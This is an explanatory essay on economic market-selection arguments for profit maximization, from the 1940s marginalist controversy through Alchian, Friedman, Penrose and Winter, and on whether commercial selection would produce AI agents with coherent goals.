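# Market selection arguments for profit maximization, and whether they apply to AI agents

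## The selection argument and its use for AI agents

Market selection is the process by which competition expands, copies or removes firms, investors or other agents according to their financial results. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have used it to defend a central assumption of their field, that firms maximize profit. They argue that firms that stray far from the most profitable course lose money and close, so the surviving firms behave much as maximizers would, even if their managers never think in those terms. Some writers on artificial intelligence reason similarly about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. If businesses keep the agents that earn money and drop the ones that waste it, commerce might produce agents with stable, consistent goals even though nobody set out to build such agents.

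The argument about AI agents is modeled on the economic one, which arose from a dispute over what businessmen told economists in surveys.

### What maximizing profit means

A firm maximizes profit when it picks the output at which revenue exceeds cost by the most. Economists usually state this condition in terms of marginal revenue, the extra money one more unit brings in, and marginal cost, the extra cost of making that unit. Another unit raises profit while marginal revenue is larger and lowers it once marginal cost is larger, so profit peaks where the two are equal.

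A free textbook chapter, OpenStax's *How Perfectly Competitive Firms Make Output Decisions*, gives the example of a small farm that sells frozen raspberries at $4 a pack:

| Packs | Total cost | Revenue | Profit | Cost of each extra pack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $165 | $240 | $75 | $1.50 |
| 70 | $190 | $280 | $90 | $2.50 |
| 80 | $230 | $320 | $90 | $4.00 |
| 90 | $296 | $360 | $64 | $6.60 |

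Each extra pack brings in $4. Going from 60 packs to 70 costs $2.50 per extra pack, so expanding raises profit. From 70 to 80, the farm breaks even on the extra packs, and beyond 80 it loses money on each one. But marginal cost can equal marginal revenue at an output that doesn't maximize profit. If the price falls to $2, the two are equal at both 20 packs and 65. Only 65 is the right choice, because at 20 packs marginal cost is still falling, so the next packs would each add to profit.

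The raspberry farm is too small to affect the price. A larger firm usually has to cut its price to sell more, and the cut applies to everything it sells. Suppose a workshop can sell ten chairs at $100 or eleven at $95. Selling the eleventh chair raises revenue from $1,000 to $1,045, so its marginal revenue is $45, not $95. To know its marginal revenue, the workshop has to know how many chairs it would sell at prices it has never charged. Critics of the theory pressed this point.

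### The dispute of the 1940s

In 1933 Joan Robinson extended marginal analysis to firms with some power over price. Six years later two Oxford economists, R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch, reported what firms said about how they set prices. *The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin 1997) describes their sample as 38 firms and unrepresentative. A large share of these firms priced at "full cost", meaning they estimated the average cost of a unit at some normal level of output and added a percentage. If a chair costs $80 and the usual markup is 25%, the price is $100. This method does not use marginal cost. Hall and Hitch said this rule of thumb could maximize profit only by accident, but they defended it by arguing that producers cannot know their demand or marginal revenue curves.

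Then came Richard Lester, an American labor economist, in 1946. Applied to hiring, marginal analysis implies that a firm takes on workers until the last one adds no more to revenue than to the wage bill, so a higher wage should mean fewer workers. Around 1940 a minimum wage had pushed up southern labor costs relative to northern ones. Yet in some of the industries concerned, employment had grown more in the South than in the North. Lester sent companies a questionnaire about how they reacted when their relative costs rose. Their most frequent answers, in order, were:

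1. make production more efficient;
2. bring in labor-saving devices;
3. put more effort into sales;
4. change prices or the quality of products;
5. cut output and employment.

The textbook reaction came last. Lester also read the top answer, and less confidently the one about labor-saving devices, as a sign that firms had been forgoing profit before their costs rose, since a profit-maximizing firm would have had no slack to cut.

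Fritz Machlup replied the same year in the same journal, the *American Economic Review*. He distrusted questionnaires in general: they reach unrepresentative samples, they can steer respondents without anyone noticing, and the answers are often ambiguous. He also argued that the findings counted against only the simplest textbook model, in which a firm under perfect competition maximizes over the short run, and that almost any other marginalist model could accommodate them. For instance, a few large firms might use full-cost pricing to keep their prices in line with one another.

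Machlup's best-remembered point was an analogy with driving. A theory of overtaking has to include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available, but an actual driver sizes up the road without calculating any of this. Twenty years later Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, complained that readers had missed half of the analogy. In fog, an economist studying traffic can predict that cars in general will slow down, but not that any particular driver will. Even the general prediction requires many cars, because the drivers of only a few might all be confident, and someone would have to study them individually. On this view, the theory of the firm concerns how firms in general respond to a change in wages or demand, so a questionnaire sent to individual managers does not test the theory.

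Accounts still differ on who won. Machlup, by then Lester's friend and colleague, had heard it said that he "won the battle but Lester won the war", but he called it a draw, since the textbooks still taught marginal analysis while the journals kept publishing alternatives. According to Mongin, most American economists considered the matter settled in favor of marginalism after a 1953 conference at which R. B. Heflebower argued that the evidence on full-cost pricing was compatible with profit maximization. Mongin harshly criticizes how they reached that conclusion. Robinson's theory gave an exact formula, (P − MC)/P = 1/e, in which P is the price, MC is marginal cost and e measures how sharply sales fall when the price rises. If e is 4, marginal cost should be three quarters of the price. Heflebower had collected evidence on margins but did not try even a rough test of the formula. He observed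 only that margins moved with demand, which is weak support for a theory that its critics had attacked with data, even if the data were poor.

### The selection reply

Machlup's driver has to judge the road correctly, but the selection argument defends profit maximization without requiring firms to judge their situation correctly. Roy Harrod sketched the argument in 1939, in a passage that HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* reproduces. He compared new business procedures to mutations and said that a procedure that began by accident may stay in use because it led to better results than its rivals. Economists still cite the versions in Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) and Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953).

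The selection argument is that firms follow many different rules, for many reasons, and some of these rules happen to produce good results. Firms that follow them make money and grow, while the others lose money, shrink and eventually close. After a while, the remaining firms behave roughly as if they had been equating marginal cost and marginal revenue. This is as-if maximization, behavior that matches what a maximizer would do, whether or not anyone in the firm calculates or intends it.

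The reply applies to Lester's survey. Suppose that wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports that he left his workforce alone. As Alchian pointed out, firms that already used little labor for their capital now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving. The industry ends up using less labor relative to capital, though no firm changed anything. The managers' answers would be accurate, but they would not test the prediction. Lester had called it "utterly impractical" for the manager of a plant with many processes to work out and equate all these marginal quantities. Friedman quoted the remark, thought it beside the point, and compared surveys of businessmen to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009), a later history, credits the essay with a major role in ending the dispute.

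### Three claims inside the reply

People who invoke selection often run together three claims that need different evidence.

- **The survival claim:** firms that behave as profit maximizers stay in business, and firms that do not disappear.
- **The market claim:** in the long run the market as a whole, with its prices and quantities, looks as if every firm maximized profit.
- **The motive claim:** the survivors have the matching motive, so that somebody or something in the firm is actually trying to maximize profit.

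In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) treat the survival claim and the market claim as separate questions. The motive claim was never part of Alchian's argument, because in his account it makes no difference what reasoning or motive led a firm to success. People add that claim afterwards, when they see a company that has lasted and infer that its owner is shrewd.

The raspberry farms show how one of the claims can be true while another is false. In the textbook example, ten identical farms each grow 80 packs, for a total of 800 at $4 a pack. If five farms grow 60 packs and five grow 100, none of them maximizes profit. The smaller growers make $75 each and the larger ones make nothing, when each could have made $90. But the total is still 800, so the price can stay at $4, and someone who saw only the price and the total would think that every farm was maximizing. Now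 suppose that all ten farmers grow 80 packs only because their grandfathers did. Their behavior and the market outcome are exactly what profit maximization would produce, but their motive is family habit.

### What any selection process needs

Selection of any kind, biological or economic, requires three conditions. The candidates must differ (*variation*). Their differences must persist or pass to copies (*inheritance*). And some candidates must last longer or multiply faster because of those differences (*differential survival*).

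Among the raspberry farms, variation means that some grow 20 packs, some 80 and some 110. Differential survival occurs because some of these quantities lose money. At $4 a pack, a farm that grows 20 loses $30 and a farm that grows 110 loses $110. Inheritance is the condition people most easily forget. If every farmer chose next year's quantity at random, losses would still drive some farmers out of business, but the unprofitable quantities would return the next year. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Sidney Winter later asked what exactly persists inside a firm, and he and Richard Nelson answered that it is routines, a firm's lasting rules of behavior.

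The unit of selection is whatever varies, gets copied and gets removed, which could be a whole firm or a single routine within it. Selection works only on variants that already exist. Blume and Easley note that if no firm in the market maximizes profit, competition cannot select one that does.

### From firms to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, with little human direction between steps. For example, a traveler asks for a trip to Lisbon under $600, and the agent searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays.

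In an essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Katja Grace (2021) defines a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. For example, a goal-directed agent told to get a parcel to Leeds by Friday would book another courier if its usual one was on strike, and look for a third if the second cancelled. A simple script would send the same order to the usual courier again.

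Goal coherence is a stronger property. A goal-coherent agent makes choices that fit one consistent set of goals across tasks and over time. For example, a coherent agent that buys things for an office might pay up to $40 to save an hour of staff time, whether it is booking flights or hiring a printer, in March or in June. An agent that pays $100 to save an hour on a flight but refuses to pay $10 to save an hour at the printer's is not coherent, because no single value of an hour fits both choices. It can still be goal-directed within each task, since it may pursue each purchase persistently. But if it had made the opposite choice each time, the office would have saved the same hour for $90 less.

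That wasted $90 is a small instance of what philosophers and AI researchers call a coherence argument. The formal standard is expected utility. An agent gives each possible outcome *o* a value *u(o)*, and for each action *a* it adds up the values, weighted by how probable the action makes them:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u(o)*

An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), any agent whose preferences break the axioms behind this rule can lose things it values. The standard example is a buyer who owns printer A, prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay $5 for each swap. After three swaps, the buyer has printer A again and $15 less.

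Grace adds on the same page that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed; there is only some pressure in that direction, on systems that are already at least a little goal-directed. A theorem cannot itself change a machine's preferences, so the pressure has to act through some process, and Grace names the main routes. An agent might notice its own losses and reform itself, or the processes that produce agents might favor coherent ones, through deliberate design or through "selection procedures directed at success". A market looks like such a procedure. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* lists another possible route to goals, in which training produces goal-directed systems without anyone intending it.

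Commercial selection is market selection applied to AI agents: developers and customers keep the agents that make or save them money, copy them and give them more work. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition will shape AI systems by natural selection. The version that concerns coherent goals goes like this:

1. **Agents differ.** Some behave more coherently than others.
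2. **Commerce keeps and copies the agents that pay.** The copies behave like the originals, and agents that lose money fall out of use.
3. **Incoherent agents earn less.** Like the office buyer, they spend money on choices that undercut one another.
4. **So the surviving agents act coherently.**
5. **So the surviving agents have coherent goals.**

Steps 1 and 2 give the conditions for selection. Step 3 is the coherence argument stated in terms of money. Step 4 is the survival claim with coherence in place of profit maximization, and step 5 is the motive claim. No step states the market claim, but its counterpart is that the AI services a business buys might look coherent as a whole while the agents behind them do not.

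Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold. If most businesses rent the same few models, there may be little variation to select from. Customers may be unable to tell which agent saved them money. Incoherence may cost nothing, since the office buyer wastes its $90 only if both the flight and the printer come up. Even if incoherence does cost something, the agent may be so cheap or so quick that customers keep it anyway. And an office may get consistent purchases from an incoherent agent because its accounting software blocks any that cost more than $40 per hour saved. The consistency then comes from the software, and the agent itself may not value an hour consistently.

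## How losses remove firms without anyone maximizing

Alchian published the weaker version of the selection argument about firms in 1950. Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman strengthened it over the next three years, and some later writers credit Alchian with claims that only Enke and Friedman made.

### Why "maximize profit" gives no instruction

Lester had complained that managers do not do the calculations described in textbooks. Alchian, drawing on the economist Gerhard Tintner, made the more basic objection that managers cannot calculate which action will bring the most profit when the future is uncertain. Each action has a distribution of outcomes, meaning a range of possible profits with a probability for each, and the distributions of different actions overlap.

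Suppose a shopkeeper has one free shelf. Umbrellas would bring $200 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, and the chances are even. Bread would bring $80 or $100, also with even chances. Umbrellas earn more on a wet day and bread earns more on a dry one, so the shopkeeper can't follow the instruction "choose whichever earns more" before knowing the weather. The instruction would work if the ranges of possible earnings did not overlap. If coffee always brought between $120 and $140, for example, it would beat bread whatever happened.

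Alchian thought the obvious repair, comparing expected profit (the probability-weighted average of the profits an action might bring), begged the question because the average ignores the spread. Expected profit is $100 for umbrellas and $90 for bread, but a shopkeeper who owes $50 in rent tonight has a good reason to stock bread. Which distribution of profits is preferable depends on the person as well as on the profits. "Maximum profit" keeps a clear meaning only afterwards, when the shopkeeper can see which product would have earned the most.

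Alchian had met this problem at work. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces it to his years as a consultant at RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Alchian studied how much labor it took to build 22 types of wartime fighters and bombers. Manufacturers predicted this with a learning curve:

log₁₀ *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*

Here *m* is the labor per pound of aircraft needed for the *N*th plane, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to past production. If *b* is about −0.32, labor falls by 20% each time the number of planes doubles. Alchian found that for a run of 1,000 planes, such predictions missed by 25% on average. With errors that large, a bomber expected to take 100,000 hours of labor could easily take more than one expected to take 110,000. He concluded in 1949 that planners could choose reliably only between programs that differed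 by more than the error. His article on firms, which he was writing at the time, also defines uncertainty as overlapping distributions.

### Realized positive profit as the test

Alchian asked which firms stay in business rather than how firms choose. He answered that firms with realized positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear. "Realized" means that the firm actually made the profit, whatever anyone expected, and "positive" means only that its revenue exceeded its costs.

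He illustrated the process with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago by roads they choose at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, without knowing anything about the drivers. The drivers on that road were lucky, though observers might call them farsighted. If someone then moves the gasoline to another road, some of the stranded cars there can start again, so the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course.

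The prediction is about the travelers as a group, just as Alchian's prediction about higher wages was about the whole industry. Adjustment is easier in the story than in real life in one respect, since the stranded drivers are still in their cars when the gasoline arrives. Bankrupt firms have usually closed, so an industry needs new firms, or enough variety among the existing ones, to respond to the next change.

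The gas stations also keep drivers going on bad routes, even one 300 miles longer than necessary. Alchian insisted that firms make positive profits by doing better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

### What long survival shows

Alchian argued that luck can account even for old firms and inherited fortunes, using a calculation by the French mathematician Émile Borel. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. The first toss puts one player in each pair ahead, and the pair stops playing when the other player catches up. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

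The chance that a pair is still playing after a large number *n* of tosses is roughly √(2/(π*n*)). For a million pairs this gives somewhat smaller numbers than Alchian's:

| Playing time | Pairs still playing |
|---|---|
| 2 tosses | 500,000 |
| 1 day | 4,700 |
| 1 year | 250 |
| 10 years | 80 |
| 1,000 years | 8 |

A new pair has less than one chance in 200 of lasting the first day, while a pair that has already lasted a year has about one chance in three of lasting another nine years. The old pairs last because one player in each has drawn thousands of tosses ahead by chance, and a lead that large takes a long time to lose. Someone who didn't know the rules might conclude from these figures that the old pairs had learned something.

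Alchian argued that nobody can infer skill from a firm's hundred years in business without knowing how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He did not conclude that old businesses are merely lucky. He even suggested that the real economy might have fewer long-lived firms than chance alone would produce.

### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian called the random model extreme and unrealistic. He used it to find out how much the removal of losing firms could explain by itself, and then added people who want to make a profit and have some foresight. Since they cannot calculate the best action, they imitate successful firms and use trial and error.

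One way to adapt is to copy what successful firms have in common. Alchian explained conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising budgets this way. Hall and Hitch had presented full-cost pricing as evidence against the textbook theory, but Alchian thought a customary markup could reflect what had worked for some firm in the past. Copying also protects managers, because a decision that departs from custom and fails is hard to excuse.

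Selection also works through imitation, since a profitable practice can spread through an industry without any firm closing. A firm that copies a rival badly may also find a better practice, which others then copy. But imitators can see which firms succeeded but don't always know why. If a bakery prospers because a station opened next door, its rivals may credit its blue awning and copy that.

The other thing people do is to try something, keep it if profit rises and drop it if profit falls. Economists had supposed that this would lead a firm to maximum profit in the end. Alchian named two conditions that would have to hold:

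1. **The firm can tell whether a trial succeeded.** It has to be able to compare the result with what other actions would have brought.
2. **The path to the best position rises all the way.** The firm never has to accept lower profit for a while to reach a higher one later.

He illustrated the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can get to the top of its own rock by always climbing, but it might have to go down first or jump to another rock to reach the top of the mound. A baker with one oven could be in the same position. Suppose the baker earns $300 from 200 loaves a day and would earn less by baking ten more or ten fewer. A baker who makes only small changes would then stay at 200, even if a second oven could bring in $450 from 500 loaves after a period of losses while the trade built up.

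The first condition fails when circumstances keep changing. If the baker raises the price in the week of a street festival, profit may go up because of the festival, and the baker can't rerun the week at the old price. The firm learns only whether it is still solvent. Alchian thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against both conditions holding in business. In his account, success comes from many firms trying many things at once, not from each firm searching its way to the best position.

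### The best of what firms tried

How common a practice becomes therefore depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely they are to survive if they do. Suppose that ten new firms adopt a practice that gives them a 90% chance of surviving each year, and 5,000 adopt one that gives them a 40% chance. A year later, about nine firms use the better practice and 2,000 use the worse one. If no firm opens, grows or copies another, the better practice becomes more common only after eight years, when about four firms use it and three use the other. Imitation could greatly speed up this shift, but a change in the market during those eight years could undo it.

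Alchian expected survival to move firms toward the optimum, writing that it "may push" the survivors' characteristics toward an optimum nobody can know. But he left open how close firms would get, and warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses will converge on the action they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

### Enke and the pressure of competition

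Stephen Enke, Alchian's colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in a 1951 passage quoted by Blume and Easley that where firms compete actively, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized their position will earn enough to survive in the long run, whether they got there by luck or by skill. An economist could then predict the behavior of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximize profit. Enke excluded industries made up of isolated monopolies.

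The raspberry farms from the textbook example show how this could work. The table gives each farm's profit at three prices, counting the farmer's own time and money as costs.

| Packs grown | Profit at $4 | Profit at $3 | Profit at $2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $75 | $15 | −$1.80 |
| 70 | $90 | $20 | $0.40 |
| 80 | $90 | $10 | −$12.40 |
| 90 | $64 | −$26 | −$51.20 |

At $4 a pack all four farms make money, so they all pass Alchian's test. High profits attract new growers, whose berries push the price down. At $3 the largest farm loses money, and at $2.72 only the farm with 70 packs covers its costs. At that price 70 packs is also the most profitable of the four quantities, so only the farm growing the most profitable quantity passes the test.

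This works only if new growers keep arriving and some of them grow about 70 packs. If every farm grew 60, each would break even at $2.75, and the price could stay there. Enke's survivors are still only the best of what farmers have tried, but with many entrants and strong competition, that may be close to the best possible. Alchian had considered this argument and objected that equating positive profit with maximum profit by assuming perfect competition hid an important difference behind an implausible assumption.

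### Friedman's stronger claim

Friedman approached the subject through two analogies. He suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbors are. This predicts thicker foliage on the south side of a tree, but less so where the tree stands on a northern slope or something shades its south side. Leaves grow where there is sun, without calculating anything. His other example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by supposing that he knows the relevant mathematics. The player doesn't do the mathematics, but he would not be an expert if he couldn't get nearly the same results in some other way.

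Friedman argued that a firm prospers and gains resources to expand when its behavior happens to match what informed maximization would recommend, even if that behavior comes from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Otherwise the firm tends to lose resources, and only outside money can keep it going. Friedman concluded that natural selection "helps to validate" the hypothesis that firms maximize their returns. He considered the hypothesis's long record of use without contradiction even more important evidence, though he admitted that this record was very hard to document.

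Friedman's passage describes only two kinds of firm, those that act like maximizers and gain resources, and those that don't and lose them. A farm that grows 60 packs when the price is $4 is neither, because it earns $75 instead of $90 but isn't losing resources. It can continue this way for as long as the price holds. For Friedman's argument to remove it, either competition of the kind Enke describes must turn the $75 into a loss, or the farms that earn $90 must grow faster, so that the smaller farm's share of the market shrinks.

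Friedman also went further than Alchian, who made predictions about the average characteristics of surviving firms. Friedman wrote that, in a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave as if they maximized with full knowledge of their costs and demand. He accepted in a footnote that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance under uncertainty, which was the problem Alchian had begun with. He therefore wrote of "expected returns", a term he made broad enough to cover both average money and average utility, and set the issue aside as not basic to his essay. Later theorists asked whether the firms that survive under risk are those that maximize average money, average utility, or neither.

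Historians disagree about how far Friedman's position was from Alchian's. Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, contrasts Alchian's warning against overconfidence with Friedman's apparent lack of that worry. *Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on evolutionary theories of organization, likewise calls Alchian's version "much milder". Levallois is less sure that Friedman departed significantly from Alchian, because he reads Alchian as expecting industries to end up full of maximizing firms. Alchian's sentence about a push toward the optimum gives that reading some support, but his distinction between positive and maximum profit and his warning about convergence are stronger evidence against it.

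The difference matters when people use the argument to defend what existing firms do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) draw on Alchian to argue that a firm's survival is some evidence of its relative efficiency, so regulators should hesitate to interfere with its practices. For example, a company's redundant layers of approval might look wasteful but protect it from the biases of its own staff. Testing this would require comparing how common redundant approvals were among failed and surviving companies. If they were just as common among the failures, finding them in the survivors would be no evidence that they help.

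### Penrose's objection

In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked the use of biological analogies in the theory of the firm. Her best argument, quoted at length in the blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020), was about where competition comes from. Darwin observed that organisms tend to multiply geometrically, yet the number in each species stays roughly constant. Many must therefore die, which creates a struggle for existence. Firms do not breed, and Penrose argued that if more of them open than a market can support, it is because people want to make money and go where they think they can. Without that motive, which Alchian's random model leaves out, nothing ensures that there will be enough firms to compete.

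A town's only bakery could waste flour for decades if nobody nearby cared about making money. It would still make a profit, so it would pass Alchian's test every year. Penrose's objection also applies to Enke's result, which requires a steady supply of rivals. Penrose doubted that real competition was intense enough to remove all but the best-adapted firms.

*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon 2023), a student conference paper, uses a small model to show what can happen when too few rivals arrive. Each of two firms chooses at random one of two inputs or an equal mix of both, and one of two products or an equal mix of both. Inputs cost more as the firms use more of them, and products sell for less as the firms make more of them. A firm that loses money closes, and a new firm that chooses at random takes its place. A firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice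 forever. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit in 16% of cases, both earn a smaller profit in 52%, and both break even in 32%. For instance, two firms that make the same product from different inputs break even, so neither changes its choice.

Garcia Gojon's model counts against the idea that removing firms that lose money is enough to produce maximizers. The model has only two firms, and once both break even, no third firm can enter and undercut them. Garcia Gojon concludes that Alchian's hypothesis is invalid, but this is too harsh, because Alchian claimed only that survivors would do better than their actual rivals.

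Alchian answered Penrose in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help. Penrose had also argued that if economists could tell which firms would survive, they would know how to make a profit. Alchian replied that someone can know the conditions for survival without knowing how to meet them in a particular case. The economist in his story knows that cars need gasoline, but knowing this would not be enough to tell a driver which road to take.

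These replies address the analogy but don't settle why new firms would enter. In her rejoinder, Penrose called intense competition a *deus ex machina*, something Alchian brought in from outside because his conclusion required it. His fuller model, in which people pursue profit and copy success, does give a reason for new firms to appear, but it does so by restoring the profit motive that the random model had removed. This makes it much harder for Alchian to say that nobody needs to want profit, though he can still say that nobody needs to maximize it.

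Penrose also had a political worry about biological analogies. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, quotes her complaint that they give the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draw attention away from human decisions and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a perfect rose by sacrificing the buds around it. She acknowledged that Alchian tried to avoid such value judgments. Late in life, she spoke well of evolutionary thinking in economics.

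### A statistical argument

Alchian's claim that he could do without biology fits Levallois's findings on the article's origins. At Stanford in 1938, Alchian learned statistics from W. Allen Wallis, who taught the methods of the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher. Fisher described evolution through birth and death rates in large populations, without following individual animals. Levallois argues that the logic of Alchian's article is statistical and comes largely from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how a gas behaves through the motions of its molecules. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the pressure of the gas is predictable because it averages over so many. Similarly, an industry can respond predictably to higher wages even if its managers behave erratically.

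The documents support Levallois, though not entirely. In November 1949 Alchian wrote to Friedman, who refereed the article for the *Journal of Political Economy*, that it tried to bring the methods of statistical mechanics and evolutionary biology into economics. In 1982, however, Alchian recalled that he had simply applied "the well-known evolutionary theory". The article needs both the statistical and the evolutionary argument. Averaging explains why an industry can be more predictable than its firms, but the average moves toward profitable behavior only if unprofitable firms shrink or close.

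The comparison with a gas also shows where the argument is weak. Averages are reliable only when there are many firms, as with Machlup's cars in fog, and their mistakes are independent. Imitation, which Alchian thought very common, makes mistakes less independent, because firms that copy the same successful rival may all be wrong together. Selection among firms also depends on inheritance, which gas molecules do not need. Levallois notes that Alchian never made clear what in a firm persists from one year to the next, an omission that both Penrose and Sidney Winter considered serious.

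## What firms must inherit for selection to work

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what a firm carries over from one year to the next. Friedman had said that competition would produce maximizing behavior whatever guided the firms, and Winter built simple models of an industry to find the conditions under which this would be true. He later recalled, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter 2016), that the conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

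For market selection to work, firms must keep following the same decision rules long enough for the profitable rules to become more common. This requires profitable firms to grow. Some firms must already be using the best rule, and new firms must not keep reintroducing the losing ones. Market conditions must also last long enough for the same rules to stay profitable.

### Behavior has to persist

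Friedman allowed a firm's behavior to come from habit, random chance or anything else. But habit and chance lead to different results.

Suppose 1,000 raspberry farmers each toss a coin every spring to decide how much to grow, and the price stays at $4 a pack. A farmer who tosses heads grows 70 packs and earns $90. A farmer who tosses tails grows 110, loses $110 and closes. After five years, about 31 farmers are left, all of whom have tossed heads every time. About half of them toss tails the next spring, because the closure of the other farms did not make the survivors any more likely to toss heads.

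Now suppose each farmer tosses the coin only once and sticks with the result. As before, about 500 farms close in the first year, but the other 500 earn $90 every year from then on. Although each farmer first chose by chance, they repeat that choice every year, so the bad choice disappears when the farms that made it close.

In the first case, selection still doesn't work if the lucky farmers expand. A farmer who doubles her land after a good year tosses the coin again the next year, this time to decide for twice as much land.

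Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces this point to Penrose's attack on Alchian's random model and quotes Winter, who wrote in 1975 that without a causal link between the characteristics of one generation and the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution". A firm can arrive at its behavior by chance, but selection cannot work if that behavior is picked at random again each year. Alchian's drivers leaving Chicago met this condition, though he did not remark on it. They picked a road at random but then stayed on it. If they had turned at random at every junction, the position of the gas stations would have predicted the next day's traffic much less accurately.

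### Rules and actions

Winter distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that produce them. A shopkeeper who always adds 20% to cost charges $12 for an item that costs $10. If the cost rises to $15, the same rule gives a price of $18. Firms have such rules for pricing, investment and research, and Winter argued that these rules supply the continuity that selection needs, even when a firm's actions change from year to year.

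This distinction is a problem for Friedman because a firm's rule affects its profit only through its actions. In Winter's model, as Tokumaru describes it, firms follow different rules for setting prices and output. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow, firms that make a loss shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry settles at a *selection equilibrium*, where every remaining firm breaks even. Several rules can survive together, as long as they lead to equally profitable actions at the equilibrium price.

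Among the raspberry farms, for instance, competition might push the price down to about $2.71, where a farm that grows 70 packs just breaks even. One farmer works out the best output for every possible price. Another grows 70 packs because her father did, and a third fills her only freezer, which happens to hold 70. All three break even, so the second and third farmers stay in business. A change in the market might drive them out, but Winter pointed out that it would have to be large and last long enough to ruin them.

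It is unclear which of these farmers has the maximizing rule. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, extended Winter's critique by asking what "maximizing" means where behavior evolves, and argued that the answer is neither obvious nor straightforward. Suppose the price stays at $4 and the calculations cost the first farmer $15 of her time each year. She earns $75, while the farmer with the inherited habit earns $90. The habit is the maximizing rule if that means the rule that earns the most money at the prices that actually occur, but the calculation is if it means the rule that picks the best output at any price. If the price varied enough, the calculation could be the maximizing rule in both senses.

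An economist who says that a rule maximizes profit has to specify the range of conditions, how often each one occurs and what it costs to follow the rule. Selection depends on the profits that firms have actually earned, so as long as the price stays the same, it favors a farmer who follows a cheap habit over one who calculates, even though the one who calculates looks much more like the textbook maximizer.

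### Growth, entry and variety

Profit changes the makeup of an industry only if profitable firms grow or other firms copy them. A brilliant baker who spends all her profits on holidays, and whom nobody copies, doesn't change the industry. A firm that earns 5% a year on its capital and reinvests four fifths of the profit grows at 4%, the same rate as a rival that earns 4% and reinvests everything. If the more profitable firm reinvests less than four fifths, it grows more slowly than its rival.

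New firms can also counteract selection. Suppose a city has 50 well-run restaurants that never close. Each year, 100 new restaurants open with a plan that loses money, and half of all the restaurants using that plan close before the next year's openings. The number of losing restaurants settles at 200 just after each round of openings, or 80% of the total. Hardly any of them last five years, but most of the city's restaurants are still badly run. In Enke's argument, entry helps selection because new growers push the price down until only the best farms can cover their costs. Whether entry helps selection depends on what rules the new firms bring with them.

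Competition cannot spread a rule that no firm follows, so selection also needs variety. *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) considers firms that *satisfice*, meaning that they keep a rule while profits are good enough and look for another when they are not. If every firm behaved like this, an industry could settle on a mediocre rule that satisfied everyone, much as both firms in Garcia Gojon's model can end up repeating a choice that only breaks even. The "innovating remnant" consists of firms that keep trying new rules anyway. Winter proved a theorem connecting selection among such firms to the textbook outcome for a competitive industry. The result gives Friedman's argument some support, but the model assumes a lot about how firms keep and change their rules.

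### How long selection takes

Even when all the other conditions hold, selection can be too slow to matter. Suppose each firm in an industry follows one of two rules, one returning 5% a year on capital and the other 4%. Firms reinvest all profits, no firm enters or copies another, and the returns never change. Firms using the better rule start with 1% of the industry's capital.

Each year the capital behind the better rule grows relative to the rest by a factor of 1.05/1.04, or slightly less than 1%. To reach half the industry it has to go from 1/99 of the other rule's capital to an equal amount, so the ratio must grow 99-fold. The number of years this takes is

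*t* = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 480

If the better rule returns 20% instead of 5%, the same calculation gives about 32 years.

| Years | Share of capital if the better rule returns 5% | Share if it returns 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 4% |
| 32 | 1.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.6% | over 99.9% |
| 480 | 50% | over 99.9% |

An advantage of one percentage point matters to the owner. Over 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $432,000 at 5% and to $324,000 at 4%. But a rule that starts out rare needs the advantage to last for centuries before it dominates. It would take 480 years to reach a half share and another 480 to reach 99%, and few industries have existed for even the first 480.

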